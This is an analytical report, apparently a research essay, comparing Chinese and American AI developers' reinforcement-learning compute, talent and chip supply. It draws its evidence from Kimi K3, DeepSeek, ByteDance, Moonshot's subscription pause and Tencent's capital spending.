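
### What Chinese developers have published

DeepSeek's figures show a large increase in the compute it uses for RL. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours for everything after pretraining and context extension, or 0.2% of the pretraining total. That understates the effort behind V3, because DeepSeek also used outputs from its R1 series, which was itself trained with RL, to teach V3 to reason. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 put the training of R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero at 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of V3's pretraining total.

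For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining and built 1,827 task environments, according to the blog post *DeepSeek V3.2*. V3.2 has as many active parameters as V3. If the 10% refers to operations and u is 1, a tenth of V3's pretraining compute is enough for about 1.1 trillion tokens of RL.

MiniMax reported in June 2025 that the RL for its M1 model used 512 H800 chips for three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 chip-hours, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Zhipu's RL spending is harder to isolate because its listing documents give a research compute total that also covers pretraining and experiments.

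The best American comparison from the same period is xAI's July 2025 announcement of Grok 4, which described RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Taken literally, the phrase means that RL used about as much compute as pretraining, roughly ten times the share that DeepSeek reported for V3.2 five months later. Both the compute and the capital explanations predict such a difference. But the phrase may refer to the size of the cluster rather than the total number of operations, and xAI's cluster was unusually large even by American standards.

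*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own report, gives 33 trillion training tokens for V4 Pro, so pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, within the range assumed earlier. *DeepSeek V4*, a third-party explainer, lists the compute used after pretraining as unspecified but of "comparable scale" to V3.2's. A tenth of V4 Pro's pretraining compute would be about 1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the corresponding amount for V3.2.

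Moonshot trained K2 in one joint RL stage, according to *Kimi K2*. For K3, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that it used RL to train nine separate versions, one for each combination of three types of work (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot's clearest figures are for sandboxes. Training and evaluation together created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images, which are packaged starting states for a virtual computer, an average of about 34 sandboxes per image.

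These numbers are hard to reconcile with the prediction of few task environments. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on another sandbox service for RL, reports "millions" of sandboxes in production use, so K3's count is large for the field. V3.2's 1,827 environments are not fairly comparable with K3's sandbox count, because one environment can supply many tasks. The count is weaker evidence about chips, because Moonshot can rent sandbox capacity, and it has worked with Alibaba Cloud on a system for running agents. A developer could also create tens of millions of sandboxes for short attempts that use little AI compute.

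The number of sandboxes is also an unreliable measure of the number of training attempts. It includes sandboxes used for evaluation, and it may include the disposable copies of finished sandboxes that Moonshot makes when it scores attempts. Some attempts fail for technical reasons. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes an audit of early RL attempts in which about 16% contained at least one fault caused by the sandbox. Repairs brought the error rate below 1%. The count also omits attempts at tasks that need no sandbox, such as many mathematics problems.

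### Teachers from inside the company

DeepSeek and Moonshot have both replaced some RL with training on stronger models, as the distillation explanation predicts, but the teachers they describe are their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models with RL, then had the final model learn from them instead of going through the mixed RL stage used for V3.2. Moonshot did the same with K3's nine teacher models, which *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes as all built in-house.

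The method also makes an outside teacher unlikely at this stage. The student model generates its own attempts, and training rewards it for each token to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student did. A developer therefore needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write, and access that returns only finished answers doesn't provide them. This stage saves little compute per token, since the student still generates every attempt and the teacher must also process it. The saving would have to come from needing fewer attempts, because the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end.

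Copying from American models would more plausibly happen before RL, when the developer fine-tunes a model on worked answers. Moonshot reports that for K2.5 it took these answers from K2, K2 Thinking and in-house expert models. This is only some evidence against heavy use of American outputs, because a company that broke a rival's terms of use would be unlikely to disclose it.

### Gains from RL

Testing the talent explanation requires knowing both how much RL improved a model and how much compute it used. Moonshot reported the improvement for K2.5 but not the compute, so its results don't show whether the improvement was large for the compute used. Accuracy on four image benchmarks kept rising with RL compute, but the compute axis of Moonshot's plot has no numbers. RL on image tasks also raised scores on text benchmarks, for example from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult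 science questions.

Answer length is an indirect measure of the scale of RL. On seven tests of mathematics, coding and science, K2.5 wrote 1.4 to 2 times as many tokens per answer as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and scored higher on only one. Longer attempts increase the compute needed for every round of RL. Moonshot found that part of this length was unnecessary. When it alternated between phases of RL with and without a limit on tokens, K2 Thinking's answers became 25% to 30% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

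The long answers could be a sign of less skilful training or of a weaker base model, which may need more steps to reach the same answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 used fewer tokens than K2.5 on all seven tests, with lower scores, so nationality alone does not explain the differences.

A second difficulty is that the gains from RL depend on pretraining. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe RL that their American company, Applied Compute, did on K3. Within a day, and after 50 training steps, K3 matched what a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days on the same coding task. They say larger models tend to improve faster on new tasks. The company sells such training, and the comparison covers one task, but the point matters for the talent test because a developer with too few chips for a large pretraining run would get poorer gains from RL even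 with excellent researchers. Poor gains are therefore evidence for the talent explanation only when the models started from a similar level.

### An estimate for Kimi K3

The only input to the RL formula that is firmly known for K3 is its 104 billion active parameters. This estimate assumes that half the sandboxes, about 25 million, each held a separate training attempt, that the average attempt ran to 50,000 tokens, and that training used each token once. K2.5 averaged 14,000 to 36,000 tokens per answer on the tests above, but agentic attempts are often longer, and K3 allows up to a million tokens.

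The total is then 25 million × 50,000, or 1.25 trillion tokens. Multiplying by 104 billion parameters and eight operations gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% to 11% of the estimate for K3's pretraining. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Assumed quantity | Low | Central | High | Resulting RL compute | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
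| Attempts | 10 million | 25 million | 51 million | 4 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 14,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 3 × 10^23 to 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 36 |
| Operations per parameter and token | 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 |

The low value for operations assumes that training uses a third of the tokens, and the high value adds a pass in which another model reads every token. With all three values low, RL took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a negligible addition to pretraining. With all three high, it took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, possibly more than pretraining.

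The largest source of error is the number of tokens per attempt. Having nine models makes this number especially hard to guess, because Moonshot trained the lower-effort ones by giving each problem a smaller token budget and penalising attempts that exceeded it. The average attempt could therefore be far shorter than the longest ones Moonshot describes.

The central estimate implies a modest amount of chip time. At LMSYS's best speed, generating 1.25 trillion tokens takes about 130,000 chip-hours, or 180 chips for a month. At a tenth of that speed, which is possible when attempts are long and uneven, it takes 1,800 chips for a month. Moonshot says its system can run an RL experiment with million-token attempts on at most a few hundred chips. A chip shortage would then limit how many such experiments Moonshot could run at once more than whether it could do RL on K3 at all.

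Anthropic's December disclosure doesn't show whether American developers do more RL than Chinese ones. Its limit of 10^26 FLOP covers RL as well as pretraining. If the smaller Claude Opus 4 models are under that limit, and Nesov's guess of 7 × 10^25 FLOP for their pretraining is right, their RL used at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That maximum is 30 times the central estimate for K3's RL but about the same as the high estimate.

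The most useful disclosure would be the total number of tokens that K3 processed during RL. It would replace the estimates of the number of attempts and the tokens per attempt, leaving only the factor of 2.5 uncertainty from the operations. A more exact count of sandboxes would barely help. If the same total and the active parameter count were also known for one American model of similar age, an analyst could check directly whether Moonshot did less RL, as the compute-constraint explanation predicts.

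## ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot: does compute or talent predict results?

Comparing Chinese developers with each other removes some of the differences that make a single model such as Kimi K3 hard to interpret. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu hire in the same labour market, work under the same laws and can read the same papers, but they have very different amounts of compute. If compute decides results, ByteDance should have the best Chinese model because it has the most compute. If talent does, the companies with the best researchers should rank highest, and the ranking should change little between releases because teams change slowly.

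### How much compute each developer has

Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan estimate American and Chinese developers' compute in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published in December 2026. They project that the top five American developers have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones, with an 80% interval of six to 18 times. They estimate that Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, has the equivalent of about 350,000 B300 chips and that DeepSeek has about 35,000. Seed's advantage over DeepSeek is thus about as large as the American advantage over China. If a tenfold difference in compute explains why American models lead, Seed's models should lead DeepSeek's by a similar distance.

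AI companies rarely publish chip counts, so an estimate of this kind has to start from other quantities. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains how this works for American developers. Epoch collects figures on a company's power capacity, its spending on compute and the data centers it uses, and works out how many chips they imply. It then converts each type of chip into a common unit:

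H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an Nvidia H100)

The peak rate is the number of 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Even for OpenAI, which has disclosed its power capacity, the 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

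Compute estimates for Chinese developers are harder to make, partly because of smuggled chips, and Epoch launched its own series without those developers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's average computing power per gigawatt, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 600,000 B300-equivalents, since a B300 is worth 2.3 to 2.5 H100s by Nvidia's specifications. If DeepSeek had 5% of these chips and an estimate left out that share, DeepSeek's true compute would be almost twice the estimate.

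Published model weights contain evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot have used some restricted chips. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue recovered traces of models' starting values from their published weights and searched for the hardware that reproduces them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026 match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while the companies' earlier models match the older Hopper chips. DePue confirmed the match for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on real Blackwell chips. The match shows which kind of chip created the starting weights, and the same kind probably did the training, but it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek or Moonshot has.

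Rented chips make it unclear whose compute to count. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, which covers six Chinese developers, describes start-ups as renting from cloud providers such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Moonshot, for example, advertised a job buying cloud compute. Alibaba's chips therefore partly serve its competitors, and an outsider cannot easily tell how many are left for its Qwen team. Epoch has the same difficulty with Google, which shares its chips between its own AI laboratory, other products and outside customers.

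The figures for Seed and DeepSeek are therefore probably less certain than the ten-to-one ratio, since errors for individual companies partly cancel in a total. The figures also refer to a later date than Epoch's. Seed and DeepSeek together have 385,000 B300-equivalents, so a ten-to-one ratio implies at least 3.85 million for the American five, or about nine million H100-equivalents. Epoch's central estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025 total 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Comparing the Seed and DeepSeek figures directly with Epoch's therefore makes the Chinese developers look better supplied than they were.

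Pilz and Khan want the American lead to grow, as their title shows. Their institute, IFP, had already warned against selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. It estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and nobody smuggled chips, and that B30A sales would shrink this advantage dramatically. Wanting a larger lead doesn't bias Pilz and Khan's estimates in an obvious direction, since they could cite a high ratio as evidence that export controls work or a low one as evidence that they need tightening. Other writers' national ratios are also close to ten. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one, and Dan Wang uses seven to one.

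### The Chinese developers ranked by results

ByteDance has the most compute of the Chinese developers with known estimates, but Moonshot has had the best results. scaling01 reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two American models. Artificial Analysis then made the index harder by adding real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng, reports that the highest Chinese model in December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 12th place with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Any ByteDance Seed model on the index therefore scored below Moonshot's under both versions.

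This is modest evidence against the view that compute decides the order. If talent decides it, and nobody knows which of six large developers has the best researchers, the chance that a company other than ByteDance leads is five in six, or 0.83. If compute decides it, ByteDance might still miss first place because of an unlucky training run or a late release, with a probability of 0.4 (an invented figure). The likelihood ratio is then about two to one in favour of talent, so a reader who initially gave the compute explanation a 50% chance would lower it to 32%.

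The shift would be smaller if Seed uses much of its compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If Seed did the same while DeepSeek kept 80% for research, Seed's research advantage would be about six to one instead of ten to one. In addition, Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro, like xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, performs poorly for its size, which hints that ByteDance gets less out of its training runs.

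The best comparison of the other developers comes from April 2026, when Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and four American companies all released models within 17 days. The scores below are from a version of Epoch AI's index that differs from the September table by up to about 0.6 points. The American compute figures are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

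| Developer | Compute | Model, with release date in April 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 158.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 156.3 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark, 8 April | 154.6 |
| Moonshot | Start-up, rents from cloud companies | Kimi K2.6, 20 April | 151.4 |
| Zhipu | Start-up, $216 million of research compute in the year to June 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April | 150.7 |
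| Alibaba | Large, runs its own cloud business | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, 20 April | 149.8 |
| DeepSeek | 80,000 to 90,000 (Pilz and Khan's projection, converted) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April | 149.7 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4.3 Beta, 17 April | 148.9 |

The four Chinese models are within 1.7 points of one another, which is about six weeks of progress at the frontier. Alibaba has enough compute to rent some of it to start-ups, yet it finished level with DeepSeek and slightly behind Moonshot and Zhipu. Epoch's 90% intervals typically extend about three points below a score and seven above it, so the true order of these four could easily be different. The scores are still fairly good evidence against a large advantage for Alibaba.

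The lead among these four developers also changes faster than their compute or staff could. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had the best score on 7 April, Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max took the lead with 153.2 on 19 May, and Kimi K3 passed that on 16 July, which makes three changes in 100 days. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes China as having a "rotating cast" of strong developers where America has three champions. Much of this rotation must come from release dates, because a developer that has just finished a training run has an advantage over one whose last run ended three months earlier, so a lead is evidence about compute or talent only if it is large or lasting.

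Kimi K3 may be such a lead. At its release it scored about four points above Qwen3.7-Max, and the general rise in scores over those two months explains only about two of those points. K3 had a larger training run, so compute may affect one company's results even where it doesn't predict how several companies rank.

The four April models from Chinese developers all scored seven to nine points below GPT-5.5. If each company depended only on its own compute, their scores should have been about as unequal as their resources. Diffusion and distillation would better explain the similar scores, because both spare companies with less compute some experiments. The comparison inside China is a weaker test of the compute-constraint explanation than the tenfold difference suggests, because limited compute could hold all the Chinese developers back from work that nobody has done before, while each can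 catch up with the others using little compute.

The order of the Chinese models is different again in *DAYJOB*, a test by the data company Surge AI in which AI agents do tax work. Tencent's Hy4 Preview was the best of them, passing 1.6% of attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 passed 0.4%, and Qwen 3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed none. These scores are too close to zero to rank the models, but they are a reason not to treat Moonshot's place at the top as settled.

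### American developers with less success than compute

If compute decides results, it should also predict the order of the American developers. Epoch's central estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 put OpenAI first, followed by Google DeepMind (1.58 million H100-equivalents), Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). All but Google released models in April 2026, and their scores follow this order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 in February, and adding two months of normal progress puts it at about 157, between OpenAI and Anthropic. With that adjustment, the two orders match completely. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, so a complete match would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

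Some of the match may arise because success leads to more compute. Anthropic, for example, rented more chips because demand for its models grew. The intervals for Google, Anthropic and Meta also overlap, so their true order could be different. But Meta and xAI still fit the pattern, because they have less compute than the companies ahead of them, even though they have a great deal by Chinese standards.

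The size of xAI's deficit is harder to explain. xAI had about half of Anthropic's compute, which would put it about three points behind at the invented slope of 10 points per tenfold increase, but Grok 4.3 Beta was seven points behind Claude Opus 4.7. It was also 0.8 points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro. That difference is well within the error, but xAI had at least seven times as much compute as Pilz and Khan project for DeepSeek, which should have put it more than eight points ahead.

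Final training runs also suggest that compute is a weak predictor of results. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is almost eight times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 2.9 points higher. Alibaba used 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a version of Qwen3-235B that also came out in July 2025. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much and scored only 2.2 points higher. By September 2026 SpaceX was renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it was short of something other than chips. It may have lacked customers rather than researchers.

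Compute predicts the order of the American leaders, but xAI has plenty of it and does no better than a Chinese start-up. This weakens the strongest form of the compute-constraint explanation, in which more chips alone would bring a Chinese developer to the frontier. The evidence is still consistent with the weaker claim that a developer cannot lead without plenty of chips, since every developer that outscored Meta's Muse Spark in April had at least as much compute as Meta on Epoch's central estimates.

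### Where researchers train, what they earn and where they go

DeepSeek's staff mostly studied at Chinese universities. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek's results therefore make it hard to argue that Chinese developers trail because they lack American training, although Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. The talent explanation could still be right about the very best researchers, because a few exceptional people could matter more than the average of the 200.

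Comparing models trained with the same amount of compute can help reveal differences in skill. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7, all released between 6 November and 22 December 2025, each used 4.2 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. They scored 146.1, 146.6 and 143.8 respectively, which put Zhipu about two and a half points behind. But by April, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was a point ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would be unexpected if Zhipu had weaker researchers. Either its team improved quickly or the December difference was mostly noise and timing. Noise is more likely, given Epoch's wide intervals.

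The higher pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice what DeepSeek offers, need not reflect a difference in skill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

research output = talent^0.5 × compute^0.5

If one company has ten times as much compute as another and the same talent, an additional researcher adds √10, or about 3.2, times as much output there, so it can afford to pay more for the same person. A two-to-one pay ratio is therefore unsurprising even if the two companies' researchers are equally good, which makes it weak evidence for the talent explanation.

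Migration is more informative because it shows which employers researchers prefer when they have a choice. According to Epoch's essay, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Chinese researchers seem to regard the United States as the most desirable place to work. However, far fewer researchers arrive now than in 2017. Researchers also leave leading companies for ones with less compute, such as when they move from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, an example Epoch gives.

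The most direct evidence would be how a company's results change after it hires such people. Meta provides the best case. It had ample compute but had reportedly discussed abandoning its largest Llama 4 model, and then hired many researchers from competitors for its new Superintelligence Labs. On 7 April 2026 Epoch's essay still treated the outcome as unknown. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which scored within two points of the Claude model that Anthropic released the following week. The talent explanation predicts this kind of near-frontier result soon after a hiring spree. But Meta's compute was probably growing as well, so the case doesn't show how much the new staff contributed.

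Evidence from China is thinner. Tencent hired OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu in 2025, and its Hy4 Preview later came first among Chinese models on Surge AI's tax test, with a score of 1.6%. One hire and one low score prove very little about the effect of talent. Tencent's compute may also have grown, since it is a large company with its own cloud business.

### Researchers may follow the compute

Supporters of the compute-constraint explanation can reasonably reply to any evidence for talent that good researchers go where the compute is. In Freedom Frequency, Wang names pay, compute and talented colleagues as attractions of America, and those colleagues are themselves partly there for the compute. On this view, the American advantage in talent is real but would shrink if the chips were elsewhere. The view also implies that export controls weaken Chinese developers both by limiting their experiments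 and by giving their best people a reason to leave.

If the reply also holds inside China, researchers there follow compute, so ByteDance should have both the most chips and the best staff, and a larger lead than compute alone would give it. Moonshot's place at the top is therefore evidence against the reply as well as against compute. Either Chinese researchers choose employers for other reasons, such as freedom to publish or a share in a growing company, or shared methods narrow the differences between labs enough to hide ByteDance's advantage in chips and staff. The reply may still hold between countries, where the differences in pay are known to be large.

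ByteDance and Alibaba are richer than the start-ups as well as better supplied with chips, which further complicates the comparison. Epoch's *Leading AI companies* page puts the AI revenue of six leading Chinese firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, so even the richer ones may have less to spend than their American competitors.

Separating the effects of talent and compute requires a large change in a developer's compute while its staff stays the same. The American rules of November 2026 may produce one. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that the rules stop overseas data centers that use advanced AI chips from supplying companies headquartered in China. A developer that rented half of its compute abroad would lose that half, while one that used only chips in China would lose none. At a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase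 in compute, halving it would set a developer back three points, or about two and a half months. If the compute-constraint explanation is right, the first developer's next models should fall behind the second's by roughly that much, whereas under the talent explanation the difference between them should stay the same.

Three points is no more than the margin of error on a single Epoch score, so the comparison would need several developers and more than one model from each, with training that began after the developers lost the rented chips. An analyst should also compare the author lists of each developer's technical reports before and after the loss. If the results worsen while the authors stay, compute was the limit. If the authors leave before the results worsen, the reply that researchers follow compute is right, and the two explanations describe one process.

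## Rationed service and AI spending: a shortage of chips or of money?

Developers short of chips and developers short of money both end up with little compute, so model sizes and rankings seldom show which is missing. How a company deals with customers and suppliers can show more. A company with too few chips to serve its paying customers has to turn some away, and one with money but no chips to buy leaves part of its budget unspent. Moonshot turned customers away in July 2026, and Tencent underspent its budget in 2025.

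### Moonshot's pause after the launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on the evening of 19 July. *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reprinted the company's full statement, which said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its estimates and were close to the limit of its cluster. Moonshot would reserve its compute for existing subscribers and reopen sales in stages as it added capacity. The next day, Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026) again cited "computing capacity constraints" and gave no date for new plans. Kimi's *Membership Subscription Benefits* lists five new plans as of 19 October, priced from 49 to 1,399 yuan a month, so sales had probably resumed within three months, though the exact date is unclear.

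The pause covered only part of Moonshot's business. Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* notes that Moonshot did not mention suspending other access to K3, such as the interface for which software developers pay per token. A subscriber pays a flat fee and may use more compute than it covers, whereas a customer who pays per token covers the cost of each request. Any company running short of chips or cash would therefore close the flat-fee service first. The new plans fit this reasoning, since the cheapest one excludes Moonshot's coding tool, Kimi Code, which every old plan included.

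Other Chinese developers have rationed service too. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its pay-per-token service for almost three weeks in February 2025, after R1 made it famous. Zhipu capped daily sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 and raised the price by at least 30% the following month. ByteDance introduced paid tiers of 68 to 500 yuan for its Doubao chatbot, which had 345 million monthly users, according to headlines from May 2026 in 每日经济新闻's *月之暗面Kimi称算力紧缺* (2026). ByteDance has the most compute of any Chinese developer whose compute has been estimated, so new charges are weak evidence that a developer is short of chips.

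Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, presented Moonshot's pause as a sign of China's chip problems. But OpenAI also paused new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for about four weeks from November 2023, after a surge in demand, even though it could legally buy any chip on the market and had Microsoft's financial backing. Demand for a new model can multiply within days, while adding a cluster takes weeks or months, so such a pause is likely after any very successful launch. Moonshot's pause is therefore only slightly more likely under a chip shortage than under ordinary bad planning.

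Moonshot's earlier prices also suggest that its capacity was not always full. In November 2025 it cut the price of output from its fast K2 service from $10 to $8 per million tokens, and the price of new input by about half (Moonshot AI, 2025). A company already selling all the tokens it could produce would have had little reason to cut prices, unless a technical improvement had just allowed it to produce more.

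Moonshot's bank balance is better evidence than the pause. The company held 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in January, according to another 每日经济新闻 headline, and CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that its two latest funding rounds totaled more than $1.2 billion. A quarter of the January cash would rent about 14,000 H800 chips for a year at $3 an hour, the top of the price range that Denain and Wu used. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more chips, so 14,000 would be enough for over 200 groups of 64. Newer chips cost more, and Moonshot also needed money for training. Still, a company with this much cash could have paid for extra capacity in July if someone had offered it at short notice.

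Serving customers also needs less capital than training. A profitable customer covers the cost of the rented chips within the month, whereas a training run costs money long before it brings in any. A shortage of money should therefore show up first in training budgets, so a developer that turns away profitable customers for months is more likely to be short of chips than of money. However, nobody outside Moonshot knows whether the subscribers it turned away would have been profitable.

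### Kimi K3 on other companies' chips

Open weights allow a stronger test because other companies can run exactly the same model on American chips, so differences in speed or price come from the host. A surge in demand at launch should slow Moonshot's own service for a few weeks, while a lasting capacity shortage should still slow it months later.

Many hosts are available for the comparison. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) name Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks among the American companies that serve Chinese models on American chips. They count at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 hosts for K3 at maximum reasoning effort.

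Speed measurements exist for two Moonshot models, K3 and the older K2.5. Artificial Analysis timed K3 at low reasoning effort on the tasks in its index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives the corresponding time for Moonshot's own service, measured after the newer K3.1 Pro came out. The K2.5 figures are in tokens per second and come from a small news site, Aigazine, so they are less reliable.

| Host | Kimi K3 (low effort), minutes per task | Kimi K2.5, tokens per second |
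|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 3.4 | no figure |
| Inco | 5.5 | no figure |
| Baseten | 6.9 | 344 |
| Fireworks | no figure | 273 |
| Novita | no figure | 52 |
| Moonshot | 16.8 | 47 |

Moonshot took five times as long as Nebius to complete a K3 task, and 2.4 times as long as Baseten. The model and tasks were the same, so longer answers cannot explain much of the difference. The delay continued after the July surge, and the K2.5 figures suggest that it also existed before the surge. This favours a lasting shortage of capacity over a short-lived problem.

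Speed is an unreliable measure of a chip shortage because hosts choose it. Handling many requests together greatly raises the chips' total output, as in LMSYS's tests of K3, but makes each customer wait longer. A host with few chips would load them heavily, but so would a host with plenty of chips that wanted higher profits. Novita ran K2.5 at nearly the same speed as Moonshot, while the slowest host in Aigazine's comparison produced only 16 tokens a second.

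Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro in a standard version that takes 38.6 minutes per task and a high-speed version that takes 16.3. The standard version costs $1.54 per million tokens on Artificial Analysis' blended measure, which combines input and output prices. The high-speed version isn't among Moonshot's five cheapest models, so it must cost at least $2.31, or 50% more. Moonshot evidently can run its models faster and charges customers for the extra chips this takes.

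Comparing prices is a weak test of whether Moonshot is short of chips, because Moonshot may influence its competitors' costs. When it released K3's weights on 27 July, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging the same as Moonshot: $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Equal prices would normally suggest that Moonshot's costs were no higher than its competitors'. But K3's licence requires any hosting business with revenue above $20 million over 12 months, including its affiliates' revenue, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. If those agreements include a fee per token, competitors' prices could match Moonshot's even if Moonshot spent more to run the model.

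Prices in China do not show a shortage either. Moonshot AI charges domestic customers 20 yuan per million input tokens and 100 yuan per million output tokens, which is almost exactly the foreign price at Rhodium Group's exchange rate. K3's blended price is 3.3 times K2.6's, but K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as the original K2, so the extra computation per token could account for roughly the whole increase without a scarcity premium.

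Later prices differ between hosts. Artificial Analysis found that Nebius was both the fastest and the cheapest host for K3 at low effort, at $1.81 per task. The next cheapest were Databricks at $1.86 and DigitalOcean at $1.93, so Moonshot wasn't among the three cheapest. Moonshot's customers therefore waited longer without getting the lowest price, as one would expect if Moonshot's compute were scarcer or more expensive than its competitors'.

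The release of K3's weights changed its availability most. Eight days after Moonshot closed its subscriptions, anyone who could use an API could buy K3 from seven hosts, though consumers who wanted Moonshot's own app still had to wait. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan argues that open weights "unlock" computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. He doesn't think the chip controls fully explain why Chinese developers publish weights, but he thinks limited compute makes publishing them more attractive. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* tracks latency and uptime for each host, and its records from July would show whether Moonshot's pay-per-token service also failed more often than the others.

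The host comparison makes it likely that Moonshot's capacity was short for longer than a launch surge would explain. It doesn't show whether Moonshot lacked chips or money, because a company that could not afford more chips would load its existing ones just as heavily. Renting foreign chips was legal until November 2026, so the chip controls did not completely block Moonshot from adding capacity. Distinguishing a chip shortage from a money shortage would require knowing what Moonshot offered to pay for more compute in July and whether anyone accepted.

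### Tencent's budget and Alibaba's

Company budgets are better evidence on that question. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent's capital expenditure, which is mostly spending on data centers and equipment, was 12.98 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier. Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025) reports that the company also expected to miss its target for the year. A shortage of chips would cause this kind of underspending, whereas a company short of money would cut its investment while sellers still had chips to offer.

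A chip shortage could explain a fall of this size. According to Goldman Sachs, Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capital expenditure on foreign chips. If Tencent followed this pattern, losing access to all foreign chips would have cut its capital expenditure by at least half. The 24% fall therefore suggests that Tencent lost access to only some foreign chips, or that it lost access to all of them and partly replaced them with Chinese chips.

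Alibaba can be compared with Tencent because the two sell to the same customers and raise money in the same markets. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* (September 2026) contrasts Tencent with Alibaba, which can make its own chips and has better access to overseas data centers. Alibaba's investment rose by almost half, from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Tencent, which has worse access to chips, cut its spending during that period.

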